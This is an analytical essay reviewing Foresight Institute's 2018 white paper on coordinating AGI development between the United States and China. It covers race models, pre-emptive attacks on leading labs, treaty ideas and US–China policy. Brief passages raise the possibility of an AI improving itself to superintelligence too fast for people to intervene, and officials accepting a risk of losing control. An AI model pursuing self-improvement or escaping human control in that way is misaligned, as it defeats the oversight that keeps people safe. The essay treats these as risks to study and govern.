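# Foresight Institute's 2018 report on AGI coordination among great powers

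## The 2018 meeting and the white paper it produced

*Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers* is a 2018 white paper by Allison Duettmann, Olga Afanasjeva and eight colleagues. It discusses how states, companies and researchers could avoid a dangerous race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Great powers are the states with the most geopolitical weight, and the paper deals mainly with the United States and China. It came out of a one-day meeting that Foresight Institute, the non-profit where Duettmann worked, held in June 2018. Foresight uses workshops, prizes and fellowships to promote technologies that it considers fundamental for the future, mainly AI, computer security and molecular nanotechnology. It holds strategy meetings like this one to head off the risks of those technologies.

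### The meeting

In August 2017, Foresight gathered 22 people in San Francisco to discuss when AGI might arrive and what policy should follow. *Artificial General Intelligence: Timeframes & Policy* (Duettmann, 2017) ended with the subjects participants most wanted to take up next: coordination among great powers, computer security, and specific ways AGI might take off. In a later survey, 72% of respondents chose great-power coordination for 2018. The white paper does not give the number of respondents, but if the survey went only to the 2017 participants, at most about 16 people chose that topic.

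In its newsletter after the meeting, Foresight Institute noted that several other AI safety groups had recently devoted grants, prizes and new jobs to coordination. Duettmann and colleagues list ten such developments with some link to the participants, including OpenAI's Charter, Google's AI Principles and a new program on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought it was a good time to exchange ideas.

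Foresight timed the day around Effective Altruism Global, a conference held on June 8–10 for people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. The white paper lists 51 participants, a few of whom joined remotely. Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind each had two people on the list, and the Future of Humanity Institute had six. Others came from smaller safety organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. The China specialists included Joe McReynolds of the Jamestown Foundation, who had edited a book on Chinese military strategy, and Qiang Xiao of the University of California, Berkeley. The list also includes computer security people and a few people from cryptocurrency firms such as ConsenSys. The newsletter's list has four names that are missing from the white paper's and omits two that are on it.

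Nobody on either list is affiliated with a government, or with a company or university in mainland China. The only Chinese institution listed is the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. So the meeting included several of the Western laboratories it was meant to influence, but no representatives of either great power.

All ten authors took part in the meeting. They were Duettmann, Afanasjeva of the AI company GoodAI, Stuart Armstrong and Jeffrey Ding of the Future of Humanity Institute, Jessica Cussins of the Future of Life Institute, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, the academics Melody Guan and Roman Yampolskiy, and Ryan Braley and Alyssa Vance from software companies.

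### The basic terms

The white paper does not settle on a definition of AGI. It notes that researchers use different words for related ideas, which creates needless disagreements and hides real ones, and it refers readers to a talk by Duettmann for an overview. The 2017 meeting had the same problem. It started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain of interest, and some participants objected that this is not the same thing as AGI. Participants' estimates of its arrival ranged from 0 to 80 years. Duettmann explains that zero meant either that civilization as a whole is already a superintelligence or that some primitive AGI already existed. The definition matters because two governments that promise each other restraint in developing AGI have to agree on what would count as AGI.

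Coordination means that actors adjust their actions in response to one another to avoid an outcome none of them wants. It does not require friendship or shared values. The white paper uses the word broadly, for anything from a treaty between states to two safety institutes telling each other what they are working on.

An AGI race is a competition to develop and deploy AGI first, for the strategic advantage that being first would bring. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, writing for GoodAI after a workshop on the same problem, warned that developers and others may ignore safety procedures or agreements to use the technology sooner, and that most people may never share in its benefits.

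In a multipolar scenario, several actors can build and control AGI; in a unipolar scenario, only one can. The 2017 participants could not agree on which would be safer. The 2018 white paper mostly assumes a multipolar world, which is natural because coordination requires more than one actor.

### The argument that coordination buys time

The white paper's central argument is that coordination would give developers more time to make AGI safe. Safety requires solving hard, time-consuming problems in ethics (what the system should aim at), technical alignment (how to make it pursue those aims) and computer security (how to keep attackers and bugs from interfering). In a race, a developer who stops to work on safety risks losing to one who does not. If the main competitors coordinate, each can slow down without handing victory to the others, giving them more time to work on all three kinds of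 problem. Duettmann and colleagues therefore want early progress on coordination, even though they call it a very hard problem in its own right.

The white paper also argues that work on coordination can start right away, because the governments, companies and institutes that would have to coordinate already exist, as do a theoretical literature and a history of earlier attempts with other technologies. It therefore recommends that actors cooperate early on concrete issues where little is at stake, such as shared curricula and agreed benchmarks for measuring progress, to create precedents and institutions they can use when much more is at stake. It treats the matter as urgent because the United States and China were exchanging tariff proposals and military competition in AI seemed to be starting. It also expects side benefits, since a world that had learned to coordinate on AGI would be better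 placed to deal with other threats, such as biological weapons. When Yampolskiy and Duettmann later invited papers for a journal issue on the subject, they summarized the case as "Multiplier effects, Pragmatism, Urgency".

The 2017 report contains an earlier version of the argument with an extra premise. Some researchers assumed that much of the technical safety work would have to wait until AGI was close, because it depends on what kind of system people build. If so, the advance work should be preparing for a pause at the right moment. Duettmann noted that others disputed the assumption, and the 2018 version does not rely on it. Dropping the premise made the argument stronger, because extra time is useful whether the technical work comes early or late.

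The white paper's claim that "any threshold progress" on coordination would be beneficial is not obviously true. If only the careful developers agree to slow down, the careless ones take the lead, and they may build AGI only a little later than it would otherwise have been built. The value of an agreement depends on whether it binds whoever is ahead, and a low-stakes agreement among willing parties does not show that it would.

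Delay also has drawbacks, which the 2017 report discusses more openly. The later AGI arrives, the more powerful the available computers will be, and the more likely an AI is to improve itself to superintelligence within weeks or even hours, too fast for people to intervene. Another argument for speed is that the risk of catastrophe continues year after year for as long as anyone who develops AGI could deploy it and cause one. Deploying a limited but transformative system early, one able to prevent a hostile takeover, would mean taking a large risk once but ending the continuing one. Duettmann presented these arguments alongside the case for delay without choosing between them. The 2018 paper hardly returns to them, although its own argument only works if the benefits of extra time outweigh the risks of waiting.

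Developers can also gain time without cooperating. A developer with a large lead can slow down alone and still stay ahead. At the 2017 meeting, one suggestion was that the leading project might launch cyberattacks on the runners-up to gain time for safety work, but some participants replied that this could destabilize everything. Wanting more time is therefore a reason to prefer agreements only if one also judges that trying to stay ahead of rivals or hobble them is more dangerous than cooperating with them.

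The precedents are less help than the executive summary implies, because a later chapter of the same white paper concludes that AGI may be harder to manage than either nuclear weapons or the space race. The argument does establish that if competition is what limits safety work, easing the competition helps every branch of that work. But the paper offers little evidence on whether coordination is any more achievable than solving the technical problems it is supposed to make room for.

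### Structure and method

The white paper has eight chapters in three parts. The part on frameworks covers theory and historical comparisons. The part on scenarios covers governments and their militaries, then private companies and their incentives to do safety research. The last part is about technology, with one chapter on computer security and one on blockchain, the kind of shared, tamper-evident ledger that cryptocurrencies run on.

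Every chapter ends with recommendations and a list of further research, and five of the eight open with what the paper calls framing effects, misunderstandings that arise because actors describe the same issue in different words and from different assumptions. For example, an American and a Chinese official may both want "good" AI but mean different things by it. The paper suggests detailed personal conversations between people from the countries concerned, and research into which signals of cooperation each side would find credible. Framing effects are one of its three priorities for further work, along with computer security and the influence of individual researchers and decision-makers.

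The opening chapter mostly surveys groundwork that safety organizations had already begun: clarifying definitions, measuring AI progress, drawing roadmaps of possible races, offering prizes for ideas, and mapping the actors. It also shows how early all this was. The advances that the authors thought had received too little attention included software that could read about as well as a second-grade child.

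The white paper is a synthesis of one day's discussion and existing literature, not a study with a repeatable method. Duettmann and colleagues report no vote on the proposals, and they seldom say whose idea something was unless they are citing a publication. When they write that "general skepticism prevails" about persuading states to use less AI in their militaries, a reader cannot tell whether most participants thought so or only a few. The recommendations are best read as ideas that informed people considered worth pursuing, which is roughly what Duettmann and colleagues mean by calling them preliminary.

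The white paper's sources are not very independent of the discussion either, because they are often earlier work by people at the meeting. Armstrong had co-written the mathematical model of AI races cited there, Ding the main study of Chinese AI policy, and Yampolskiy the proposal for an AGI treaty. The most frequently cited source in the part on technology is a 2017 paper by Duettmann and two Foresight colleagues. This does not make the claims wrong, and these people were among the few who had written on such questions.

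The authors also write that their generally Western backgrounds shaped the paper, that they have probably missed some framing effects, and that others are likely present in their text. The warning is fair for a paper about China with so little participation from China, but they do not say which claims the reader should trust less.

### The series and its influence

The white paper is the second of three reports. The 2017 report, written by Duettmann alone, covered AGI timelines, computer security, near-term harms from AI and, more briefly, cooperation between great powers. The 2018 paper focused entirely on that last topic. The third, *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, covered a meeting on June 20, 2019, where participants looked for concrete projects and ways to recast adversarial questions in cooperative terms. It also improved on the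 earlier method. For instance, it named the people who chaired and summarized the geopolitical sessions, so readers can see who was responsible for each summary.

The 2018 paper's influence is clearest in that successor, where Brian Tse, a researcher at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, opened his session on China by quoting the paper's recommendation to begin with low-stakes issues. He then suggested partnerships between laboratories, industry and academic consortia, and expert communities. He also found that no mechanism yet existed for Chinese and foreign actors to reduce AI risks together, and proposed an initiative to create one.

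Two of the report's authors, Yampolskiy and Duettmann, invited papers for *Artificial Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy*, a special issue of an academic journal. In it they repeated the point about side benefits for other risks, and the issue later became a book. Foresight Institute moved toward the technological part of the 2018 agenda. It held workshops on cryptography, security and AI in 2022 and 2023, and started a grants program for AI security, cryptographic tools and beneficial multipolar scenarios.

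There is little evidence of influence beyond this circle. *Advanced AI Governance*, a long literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists smart contracts (blockchain programs that carry out agreed terms automatically) and a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" among the field's ideas, and the 2018 white paper discusses both. The treaty idea came from Yampolskiy's earlier work, however, so its inclusion in the review is weak evidence of who read the white paper. Much larger institutions have since taken up the subject. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) starts from the expectation that competition over AGI, particularly between the United States and China, will intensify as the technology comes within reach. This shows that Foresight chose an important subject early, but not that its white paper led others to work on it.

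## Why the report expected an AGI race to be hard to manage

Duettmann and colleagues thought that more actors would be tempted to pursue AGI than had been tempted by nuclear weapons or space travel, that it might become cheap enough for small groups to build, and that outsiders would struggle to see who was building it. They also feared that rivals would have a reason to attack an actor that was close to building AGI. To explain why the race itself would be dangerous, they relied on a mathematical model in which competing teams give up safety to gain speed.

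### Comparison with the nuclear and space races

The white paper compares the nuclear, space and AGI races on incentives, capabilities and monitoring. On incentives, Duettmann and colleagues argue that states had a strong reason to keep coordinating on nuclear weapons because an attack would likely kill millions of people, which is rarely attractive even to the attacker. They expected a stronger pull toward building AGI because it promises profits. The space race was more like an AGI race in this respect, since countries had reasons to develop space technology even without a rival. But the loser of the space race lost only national pride and some military advantage, whereas falling behind on AGI could be catastrophic.

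The nuclear half of this comparison mixes up using a weapon with building one. Building AGI corresponds to acquiring a bomb, and the horror of nuclear war did not stop states from doing that. The point about profit still holds, because a company can sell every improved AI system on the way to AGI, while nobody would buy a half-finished bomb.

Nuclear weapons and rockets were so expensive that only governments could realistically build them. Duettmann and colleagues thought AI was becoming more accessible to smaller actors because development costs were falling, researchers were sharing many models openly, and access to distributed computing was removing the need for expensive server farms. They acknowledged that AGI's cost was unknown and might be very high, and thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that small actors could afford it. Joint projects such as the International Space Station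 attract partners because they can often outspend anyone who stays out. A small group that could build AGI alone would have less reason to join such a project.

The third difference is that AGI development is harder to monitor. Making nuclear weapons takes distinctive resources, and both nuclear and rocket sites are large enough for satellites to watch. But dangerous AI research looks much like useful civilian research, and nobody knew how much hardware AGI would need. According to the white paper, it is therefore doubtful that anyone could reliably monitor all the developers.

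### Access to computing power

A later chapter of the same white paper weakens the claim about small actors. Duettmann and colleagues observe there that students and smaller industrial labs had far less computing power than OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and that even well-funded university labs could rent only a moderate amount. At GoodAI's 2017 workshop, Rosa and colleagues had said that AGI might take a large, infrastructure-heavy project, or that a few key insights might be enough and could come from a small group, as Google Search did.

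Evidence since 2018 favors a large project over a small group. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing AI companies, treats chips, data centers and electricity as a leading lab's main input and assumes that the installed amount doubles every six months. Europe has money and good universities, but *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that it hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. A small group would have even more trouble keeping up, so it is unlikely to reach AGI first.

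A lag of 6 to 12 months is also short given how little of the hardware Europe has, which suggests that capabilities spread quickly once the leaders have shown what is possible. So the white paper was probably wrong to worry about small groups leading the race, but right that it would be hard for a few actors to keep AGI to themselves.

The concentration of hardware makes coordination somewhat easier than Duettmann and colleagues expected. A joint project could again outspend outsiders, and large data centers are easier to find than software. Duettmann's 2017 report had already noted that hardware, unlike software, is relatively easy to monitor. But an inspector who finds a data center still does not know what its owner is training there.

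### Baum's survey of AGI projects

One piece of evidence in the white paper points toward cooperation. In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who also attended the 2018 meeting, tried to identify every project seeking to build AGI and found 45. Just over half were in the United States, and almost all the others were in countries allied with it. The few in China and Russia all had strong ties to Western organizations or to international academia. The only projects with military connections were a few American academic projects with military funding. Many projects collaborated or shared team members. Duettmann and colleagues conclude that the landscape was "relatively cooperative".

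This reading is generous, because a count of projects gives a small university group the same weight as DeepMind, and friendly relations among dozens of mostly academic and commercial projects are weak evidence of how a few rich companies will behave when one of them is close to AGI. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But the accord has no penalties and, as Gan points out, does not address how fast they develop AI.

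### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

The white paper cites a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

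A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets μ as the average difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

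Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by choosing one just below 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. So it would cut its safety, and the leader would have to respond. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win, which would gain it nothing because losing is already worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The leader then wins with a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

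In general, the leader's safety level is D/e, where D is its lead, if D is smaller than e. With a bigger lead, it can choose complete safety.

A large lead is less likely with more competitors, because a larger field is more likely to contain a close second. For n teams, the expected gap between the best and the second best is μ/(n + 1), where μ is the maximum capability. The gap is a third of the maximum with two teams and a sixth with five.

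Information can also raise the chance of disaster. The table shows that chance, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ and e both set to 0.5.

| Whose capability the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about their capabilities, in which case two teams both choose a safety level of 0.5. If they can see each other's capability, the leader chooses a higher level only when its lead is above 0.25, which happens one time in four. Otherwise, it chooses a lower one. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it if teams know only their own capability and μ is high.

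Duettmann and colleagues conclude that sharing information about capabilities helps when one team is far ahead but could be disastrous when the teams are level. They add that the strongest effect of sharing in practice is likely to be greater trust. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from Armstrong and colleagues' model, because enmity in the model is fixed and teams cannot learn to trust each other. Armstrong and colleagues do recommend building trust and merging teams, and they warn that secrecy could hinder both.

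Gan's model gives a more favorable result for a different kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. A lab gives up its lead when it shares how it made its progress, whereas revealing only how far it has got helps its rivals decide how much safety to sacrifice. Real publication falls short of the model's full and immediate sharing because it is delayed, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read it too.

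Gan also estimates how much racing speeds up AI development. In the scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule for all three would stretch this to 69 months, while restraint by one lab alone would add much less time. These figures are illustrations, not predictions, because Gan took the 18 months as an input and adjusted the strength of the competition until the labs chose to race that fast.

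Both models assume that labs calculate their interests correctly, and there is some evidence that real people behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This fits the mechanism in the 2013 model, where the leader gives up safety because the team behind it might do so. However, the experiment was a game in which participants were not risking a company or a country.

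There is also a dispute about whether racing is rational. Supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the benefits may be smaller than they look and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If they are right, the incentive to compete rests partly on a mistake, which governments might be persuaded to correct without a treaty.

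### The incentive to attack the leader

In the 2013 model, a team that is behind can respond only by taking more risks with its own AI. Duettmann and colleagues consider what happens if it can also stop the leader. The closer one actor seems to AGI, they argue, the stronger its rivals' incentive to prevent deployment, "potentially at all costs". The leader may promise that its AI is safe and will benefit everyone, but this is hard to prove technically, and its rivals may not share its values. Because suspicion is enough to create this incentive, AGI could make nuclear war more likely before anyone has built it.

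A large lead makes the leader a target, which seriously complicates the model, where a large lead is good because it lets the leader be careful. Rosa and colleagues had listed how to stop the first developers of AGI from becoming a target among their workshop's open questions.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by being ready to sabotage any project that came close. The collection that RAND published later that year gives several reasons to doubt that such threats would work predictably. Karl Mueller, who writes there about preventing attacks on AGI projects, lists methods ranging from missile strikes and cyberattacks to sabotage and assassination. Many of these could be covert. A state that cannot tell who attacked it has trouble threatening retaliation, so it may have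 to rely on protecting its facilities or on making restraint more attractive to its rivals, for example by sharing technology.

Mueller also questions whether rivals would want to attack. China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal the results and try to put them to better use. Attacking the companies would then be counterproductive. But a state that already had AGI might attack others to preserve its advantage, a danger the white paper does not discuss.

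James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection, challenges the premise that falling behind would be fatal. He argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in destroying a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, defenders can use decoys, and nobody can test such an attack in realistic conditions. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways of delivering a bomb, such as smuggling it in. A nuclear power that lost the AGI race would therefore still be extremely hard to conquer, and would have less reason to start a war to avoid losing.

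I find no comparable answer in the white paper, which treats an AGI-enabled takeover as possible without asking how it would overcome nuclear weapons.

But Fearon's reassurance helps only if leaders believe it. As Mueller stresses, decision-makers' expectations of AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

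Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself the problem because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. The 2013 model raises another problem for Kreps's suggestion, because in a close race, transparency that makes an attack less likely may also make an accident more likely.

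### One leader or several

If a large lead in the race makes an attack more likely and a small lead makes actors less cautious, it is unclear how many actors should be able to build AGI. The three Foresight reports treat this question differently.

In Duettmann's 2017 report, participants who supported a multipolar world pointed to totalitarian regimes and argued that checks and balances among many actors are safer than trusting a small elite. Others objected that such a world is stable only if defense stays stronger than offense, or if each actor can always strike back. If actors have conflicting goals and each occasionally gains a brief military advantage, each has a reason to attack while it is ahead, because it expects a rival to be ahead later.

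Supporters of a unipolar world replied that a single leader could slow down when safety required it. But that leader would have to stay ahead while others threatened its position, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

The 2018 white paper does not use the word "multipolar" or discuss this debate, but its pre-emption argument counts against a unipolar outcome, or at least against the period when one actor is pulling ahead.

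The 2019 report comes closest to taking a side. In one session, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Duettmann presented a draft book that favors a long-term multipolar world, in which many human and artificial intelligences cooperate voluntarily. Duettmann warns in the summary that centralizing AI capability could provoke a first strike, and even a nuclear winter. In a session chaired by the economist Robin Hanson, participants listed the risks of a decentralized world: small groups able to cause mass destruction, permanent conflict, declining human influence, and competition so harsh that it eventually eliminates consciousness. The first session reflects its chairs' own project, so it does not show that participants had settled the question they left open in 2017.

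### The proposed treaty and task force

The white paper's discussion of how to manage a race draws on *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018), whose title refers to mutually assured destruction. *Beyond MAD?* first proposes a Benevolent AGI Treaty, to be ratified by all members of the United Nations. Countries would pool resources under a special UN agency to build the world's first and only AGI, and treat it as a public good. The project would be modeled on the International Space Station. In the terms of the 2017 debate, the result would be a unipolar world created by agreement.

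Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's second proposal is a global task force that would track government and corporate AGI programs and have legal authority to freeze or terminate those that break the treaty. They consider this less likely than the joint project, since it is perhaps easier to unite people to build something than to create a body that forbids things. They also admit that the joint project would need better coordination than the space station does. Both proposals therefore require much of the cooperation they are meant to produce.

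Duettmann and colleagues concede the enforcement problem by quoting the 2017 report on a similar idea, a global council on AI safety. Such a council's resolutions would lack force without an efficient way to make decisions and sufficient incentives to obey them. The 2017 report suggested sorting AI systems into permitted and forbidden levels, but noted that many limits on software would be hard to monitor and enforce. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons implies that enforcement would be even harder. If nobody can safely invade a nuclear power, no task force can shut down an American or Chinese program against its government's will.

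Verification is the other obstacle. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are closely integrated and often work identically, so inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets to check compliance. This supports the white paper's view that outsiders cannot easily tell dangerous AI work from harmless work, even though the largest computing sites are now hard to hide.

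Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, using watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to lucrative markets. A cartel looks more achievable than a treaty that every country must ratify, but it addresses a narrower problem. An AGI built by a company for civilian purposes could still be dangerous, and correctly labeling it as civilian would not slow the race to build it.

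## The United States and China

No treaty or cartel could slow an AGI race if the United States and China did not join. Duettmann and colleagues use the two countries as their test case for coordination among great powers. They think misunderstanding makes the rivalry worse, and they doubt governments will lead in easing it. They put more hope in experts who know one another personally.

### Misunderstandings between the two countries

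Western negotiators may take "good" AI to mean AI that respects human rights, while Chinese negotiators may not. Duettmann and colleagues therefore suggest looking for definitions of the social good that do not start from individual rights. This might make agreement easier, but negotiators who consider mass surveillance one of AI's main dangers would be giving up part of what they came to negotiate for.

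The word "safety" can also cause misunderstanding, because Chinese listeners might take it to be the opposite of efficiency. The white paper calls efficiency a core value in China, citing how quickly the country was deploying self-driving cars. A simpler problem, which the white paper does not mention, is that the usual Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so a proposal about preventing accidents can sound like one about national defense.

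Each side may also misjudge how the other works. Americans tend to discuss AI in terms of markets, even when government policy would explain more about China, while Chinese observers may underestimate the role of markets in the United States. Duettmann and colleagues saw public commitments by American companies as useful signals, but doubted that similar statements from Chinese organizations would be credible. They thought a signal from China's political leaders would count for more.

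The report cites Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which describes many agencies and companies with different agendas, to counter the common American picture of a single plan run from Beijing. But elsewhere it describes China's military and civilian sectors as "fused around national priorities", and its remark that Asian consumers tend to see AI as "cute" is the kind of stereotype it warns against.

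Military claims are especially easy to exaggerate. An expert who makes a translated Chinese document sound more alarming may gain attention and a better reputation. If officials on the other side respond with alarming claims of their own, each country has more evidence that the other is hostile. The white paper appears to contain an example of this.

### The $150 billion figure

Duettmann and colleagues write that China had "severely outspent" the US government on AI. They compare an estimated $1.2 billion of American spending on unclassified AI programs in 2016 with the $150 billion that China's government had committed in its then-current five-year plan, quoting both figures from a 2018 article they attribute to a writer named Larson.

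Even if both numbers were right, the comparison would be misleading, because the American figure covers one year and the $150 billion covers five. Spread evenly, $150 billion is $30 billion a year, or 25 times the American figure instead of 125 times.

But the Chinese number is almost certainly not government spending. It seems to be a target for the size of an industry that somebody mistook for a budget. The AI plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017 set 2030 targets of 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, for the country's core AI industry and 10 trillion yuan for related industries. The white paper gives the larger target, as $1.5 trillion, a few pages earlier as a goal for the size of the industry.

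In 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that China's public spending on AI research had been a few billion dollars in 2018. They were fairly confident that it was not tens of billions. A few billion dollars is much closer to the American figure.

In the white paper, Duettmann and colleagues cite the $150 billion, along with research on AI for fighter planes and military decisions, as evidence that military competition was already under way. That research existed whatever the budget was, so the error does not refute the claim. They also make the sensible point that Chinese officials had reason to worry about American military spending, since DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was the largest government funder of AI research in the United States. The error undermines this point, because an American who believed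 that China was spending 125 times as much would find it hard to take seriously.

### How the two governments compared in 2018

China looked better organized than the United States. It had a national plan, while the United States had three reports from the Obama administration that did not form a strategy. China was also making rapid progress in hardware, data, talent and companies. Some Chinese scholars and policymakers were paying attention to making AI reliable and controllable. Most Chinese researchers thought AGI was too distant to worry about, although a few well-known ones opposed building it.

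Duettmann and colleagues also thought that China's leaders understood technology better than America's, since many had trained as engineers. Program managers at American research agencies often knew their fields well, but they seldom wrote policy and tended to return to industry. Policymakers were in Washington, far from the companies around San Francisco. The American problem is real, but an engineering degree is weak evidence that a leader understands machine learning.

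The United States had an advantage in immigration because it had admitted skilled foreigners for decades, while China was only starting to attract them with ten-year visas. Duettmann and colleagues recommend that countries let foreign machine learning PhDs stay longer after they graduate, which they hope would build friendships across borders. But their executive summary describes the change as "focused on talent attraction". A Chinese official could reasonably see an American effort to keep China's best graduates as part of the AGI race.

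The most specific prediction in the white paper's comparison was that China would try out fully autonomous driving zones within a couple of years, about five years ahead of the United States, because China's government can make quick decisions.

The expected Chinese lead in driverless cars did not appear. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. The Chinese company Baidu received its first permits to charge for fully driverless rides, in Wuhan and Chongqing, in August 2022. The white paper had compared the two national governments and overlooked the US states. Waymo did not have to wait for Congress, because Arizona's governor had already allowed driverless cars on the state's roads.

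### The forecast that Washington would ignore AI

Duettmann and colleagues expected Congress, the White House and the courts to "largely ignore the issue". They argued that the federal government had been losing its ability to carry out any kind of policy since about the 1970s. They cited how few bills Congress passed, how often it missed the October 1 deadline for spending bills, and the number of motions to cut off debate in the Senate. They rejected divided government as the cause, because every law of Ronald Reagan's presidency had to pass a Democratic-majority House. They thought any government action would depend mostly on existing policies and the priorities of individual leaders in the executive branch.

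The forecast of neglect was wrong, as the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the rules were tightened again in November 2026 to cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The best AI chip Chinese companies could then buy with a license was Nvidia's second-tier H200.

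The reasoning behind the forecast holds up better. Gridlock in Congress prevents new laws, but the Commerce Department did not need one in 2022 because it could rely on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress had passed in August 2018, two months after Foresight's meeting. Old law and the priorities of the executive branch determined much of American policy, as Duettmann and colleagues had expected, but they underestimated how much a president can do under existing law.

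A US president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders on AI. Joe Biden issued a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Chinese negotiators therefore have to consider whether an American promise on AI will last beyond the next election.

In 2022, Congress also approved more than $50 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, which is hard to call a marginal effect.

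### Why the white paper preferred individuals to governments

Duettmann and colleagues thought governments were unlikely to agree to use less AI in their militaries, because each expected the other to use more. They also had wider doubts, because states had arguably pursued the wrong goals in the nuclear arms race, large institutions are slow, and committees have a poor record of carrying out long plans. Direct talks between the two militaries seemed unrealistic. American and Russian diplomats had negotiated over nuclear weapons, but only after the weapons had spread.

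Individuals have more freedom to act. The white paper recommends technical workshops in different countries and small meetings with particular officials. It prefers small meetings because large media events encourage both sides to treat each other as adversaries. People who meet regularly could come to trust each other and coordinate quickly in a crisis.

Researchers could also establish norms, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, before governments were ready to make rules. At first, anyone who broke the norm would lose the respect of colleagues, and good researchers might refuse to work for a company with a bad reputation. Governments could later turn the norm into law. Duettmann and colleagues were unsure whether such refusals would be possible or effective outside the West.

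They also doubted that social pressure would be strong enough. People usually follow norms when little is at stake, and can learn from the occasional failure. A company or state that expects a decisive advantage from AGI might accept its peers' contempt, and a failure could be too serious to learn from. Norms would then need the force of law, which only governments can provide, but the proposal turns to researchers because governments are unlikely to act.

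Scientists have since tried something close to what the white paper recommended. In March 2024, a group that included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This shows that Chinese and Western experts can agree on specific limits, even for the most dangerous uses of AI, but the agreement does not bind any company or government.

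Duettmann and colleagues also suggest promoting safety through films, which are popular in China and have influenced American policy. In 1983, Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. He asked whether that could really happen, which led to a presidential directive on computer security. However, Reagan could issue that directive without Soviet agreement, while coordination on AGI would require agreement between countries. Duettmann and colleagues concede that even a public in favor of cooperation might not be able to stop a military arms race.

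The report's most ambitious idea is a contest to build the most secure and predictable AI instead of the most capable. It offers this only as a subject for further research. The United States and China could remain rivals while competing for something harmless. It is unclear what the winner would get. Praise alone would not remove the incentive to trade safety for speed, so safety would have to bring customers, contracts or influence. However, predictability has military uses, because a general is more likely to deploy a weapon that behaves as expected.

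### Starting with low-stakes problems

The white paper's main example of an easier place to begin was self-driving cars. Both countries had to decide who is liable for a crash and how safe a driverless car has to be. If China did so first, the United States could learn from its experience. The discussions would also create contacts that officials could use later for AGI. The white paper also recommended action to keep autonomous drones away from terrorists, which is in both governments' interest.

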